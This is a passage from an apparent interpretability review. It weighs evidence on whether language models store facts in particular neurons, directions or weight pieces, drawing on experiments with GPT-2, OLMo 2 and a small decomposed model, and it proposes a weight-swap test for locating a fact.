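In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested knowledge neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 small. Balogh had already identified 27 of its 3,072 neurons as a group that regulates the block's general effect on predictions. Several of them push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and".

Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of each 20 belonged to the group of 27, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each made the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. A neuron that stored only the capital of France should not also rank high for prompts about Berlin, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold.

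Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 prompts, hardly changed on two and fell on one. Balogh concludes that these neurons favour common words over the factual answer, which is already in the residual stream before the last MLP block runs. For example, the stream already favours "moon" at that point for the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the".

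In a second experiment, Balogh tested whether the block's other neurons, about 3,040 of them, could produce the facts by themselves. Their summed contributions placed the correct word in the top ten on only 18 of 160 factual prompts, mostly where the context left few possibilities, such as the unit of time after "300,000 km per". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

These results are good evidence that the high-scoring neurons in this block adjust the strength of the model's outputs more than they store individual facts. The results cover one layer of one model with 124 million parameters, and the comparison with knowledge neurons used only 20 prompts. The chance figure of 0.18 also makes the contrast look larger than it is, because the 27 neurons have large general effects and would rank high in most searches for influence, as Balogh acknowledges. The repetition of the same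 neurons across unrelated facts is more convincing than that contrast.

The 8-point rise is also puzzling. For a single neuron, exact integrated gradients give the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero, so removing any one neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. Either the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, or removing many neurons together had a different effect from removing each alone. In the first case, the list would include neurons that make the answer less likely, and nobody would expect those to store it.

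The experiment also doesn't overturn the BERT results, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it, and the search for these neurons covered every layer. Taking the top 20 neurons from one layer always returns 20 neurons, even if that layer holds no facts.

Other evidence supports a larger role for middle layers. Balogh accepts a finding by Mor Geva and colleagues that MLP blocks there promote the correct facts, and suggests that the last block has a different task because it receives a nearly finished prediction. In Balogh's moon example, the MLP block one layer before the last puts "moon" ahead of "planet". Guo and colleagues' edits to the layers where a model looks up a fact were thorough, which also supports a larger role for middle layers. Balogh also suggests that ROME edits change routing instead of stored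 facts, but this needs separate tests because ROME usually edits earlier layers.

### Facts that share the same neurons

A model can hold separate pieces of information without giving each its own neuron. Suppose a prompt about fact A sets two neurons to (1, 1), and a prompt about fact B sets them to (1, −1). One later component adds the two activations, which gives 2 for A and 0 for B. Another subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0 for A and 2 for B. Each component therefore responds to only one of the two facts.

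Removing either neuron reduces both signals from 2 to 1. A search over single neurons would find two general-purpose parts and no specific store, while a search over directions would find one specific direction for each fact. Low specificity in neurons may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong units. Two recent methods divide the weights into other units.

### Shared and narrowly used directions

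Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separate directions in the weights that many texts use from those that few texts use. They rely on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For each MLP matrix W they studied:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens, and record the inputs x to the matrix and the gradients g at its outputs.
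2. Average xxᵀ to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of each. Those of A, written v_j, are directions in the input, and their eigenvalues μ_j measure how large the inputs typically are along them. Those of G, written u_i, are directions in the output, and their eigenvalues λ_i measure how much the loss depends on them.
4. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ C_ij·u_i·v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j.
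5. Score each piece by λ_i·μ_j, keep the highest-scoring pieces until they make up a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

If the eigenvalues are λ = (4, 1) and μ = (3, 1), the four pieces score 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total of 20, so a 60% threshold keeps that piece and deletes the other three.

A single memorised passage can produce very high curvature in its own direction, but averaging over many texts greatly reduces it. If 1,000 texts all have a curvature of 2 in a shared direction, and one of them also has a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other text uses, the averages are 2 and 0.1. The procedure therefore keeps the shared direction and deletes the one used by the single text.

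The main experiment used the 60% threshold and edited two MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The table gives the share of the original score that the edited model kept.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recalled facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
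| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find and report a fact from a text it was given, but did worse when it had to supply the fact itself. Damage to general reading or answering ability would have affected both tasks, so the deleted directions seem to contribute to recall, either by storing facts or by helping to retrieve them. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% of its original value for questions about which person runs a company, but changed by only a few points for some common relations, such as a country's largest city.

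The average curvature in this method approximates Fisher information, one of the sensitivity scores described earlier. Reciting memorised text depended heavily on directions with low average sensitivity, so a search for the most sensitive weights across general text would have ranked those directions last. Their sensitivity on one memorised passage could still be high.

The drop in arithmetic shows that a direction that few tasks use does not necessarily hold a stored fact. On one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorised sums, or its method of calculating may depend on precise directions that other tasks rarely use.

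There are also reasons to doubt that the deleted directions hold all of the memorised text and nothing else. The edit slightly damaged general prediction, raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 19.0 to 22.8. Another edit removed parts of the weights selected by singular value decomposition, without curvature data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it suppressed memorised text almost as well, leaving 17.5% of a set of famous quotations intact, against 16.1% for the curvature method, though the gap was larger in a smaller model. The researchers also chose which layers to edit by testing how well each choice suppressed memorised text, so the success in layers 23 to 25 doesn't show that memories are only there. They don't claim that the edit fully removed the memories, which might return after more training.

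### Units other than heads and layers

The curvature method sorts directions by how widely the model uses them. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead try to find the separate operations that a model performs. Their method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix into many pieces of the form uvᵀ. Such a piece responds to one direction v in its input and writes along one direction u. Training searches for pieces that meet four requirements:

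- Together they add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible at each token.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, leaves the predictions almost unchanged.
- Each piece does as little as possible.

The third requirement is needed because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the logit. A test that only removed all the apparently unneeded pieces together would wrongly count both as unused. During training, a second neural network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token. The method then weakens the pieces that seem unneeded, sometimes at random and sometimes in whichever combination does the most damage.

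Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces in all, but needed only 205 on average at each token. Giving the method up to eight times as much capacity didn't increase the number of pieces it used, which suggests that the number reflects the model's structure.

Some of the pieces span several attention heads. In one layer, two pieces that are active on almost every token jointly direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their joint effect eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. A ranking of heads would have split this one operation among several components. The spread varies by operation. Another piece, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", was mostly in two of the layer's six heads.

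This last piece also shows why a response to some content isn't evidence that the model uses that content. The piece responded strongly to "is" after many different words, but it usually mattered for the prediction only after words such as "it" or "there". Attention depends on a match between two pieces, and in other sentences the matching piece was missing. A probe on this piece alone would have detected "is" whether or not the piece mattered for the prediction.

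The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the necessary pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for "necessary". The original model reached that range after about 8% to 12% of its training computation. The third requirement also holds only for mild attacks. When Braun and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of unneeded pieces, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but it is unclear from these results how many of the pieces are the model's real operations.

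The examples studied so far mostly concern attention and patterns of words. They show that attention heads can be the wrong units for describing a computation, but they don't locate a fact or a broad concept. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives equally clear results in a model with billions of parameters.

### The strongest case for a location

The case for storage is strongest for arbitrary facts. The prompt "The capital of Canada is" doesn't contain the word "Ottawa", and no general rule leads from one to the other, so the model's weights must supply the connection. Researchers have not settled how compact this storage is, or whether its natural unit is a neuron, a direction or a group of components across several layers. A claim of storage needs to specify the unit and its size, because the claim is trivially true of the whole model.

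Lee and colleagues, and Boglioni and colleagues, each confined new facts to chosen weights. Their experiments show that a model can store facts in a small set of weights, but not that ordinary training stores them this way.

The most convincing test would swap weights between two models. A researcher would take two identical copies of a model and train one on the statement that an invented country's capital is Lorvik and the other on the statement that it is Tamsel, keeping all other training data the same. The researcher would choose a candidate unit using some of the prompts about the capital, then swap only that unit's weights between the models. If the unit stores the capital, the two models' answers should also swap.

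Swapping weights between models gives better evidence than an optimised edit, because no one trains the unit to give the new answer after the swap. The new city's name must come from the transferred weights, or from a difference that they select in the other model. A part that only controls an answer's strength could make the old answer stronger or weaker but couldn't supply the other city. Swapping a part that only relays information would have no effect if its weights were the same in both models.

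Several further results would be needed before calling the unit the location of the fact:

- The answers also swap for new wordings, for the reversed question, and for questions that require an inference from the capital.
- Other facts about the country, and the capitals of other countries, stay the same.
- The effect disappears when the researcher stops later components from receiving the unit's output.
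- Swapping other units of the same size, including units matched for how much training changed them, has little effect.
- After the unit's removal, the model relearns the capital no faster than a model that never knew it, which would count against hidden copies.

Even then, the test would locate only a fact that fine-tuning had added. A fact from the original training could be more spread out, because it may have appeared in thousands of contexts. Testing this would require training two models from scratch on data that differ only in that fact. Their weights might differ in so many other ways that a unit transferred from one would not work in the other.

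The case is weaker for a broad disposition, such as preferring a larger reward later to a smaller one now. A model could produce that preference from several general abilities, including comparing amounts, understanding dates and imitating cautious advice, so there may be no single piece of information for a component to store. If a component did store the preference, changing that component would have to shift choices about money, health and work consistently, in written answers as well as in scores for A and B. The model should still be able to say which reward comes later. If that ability changed too, the component might instead hold information about time that the preference relies on.
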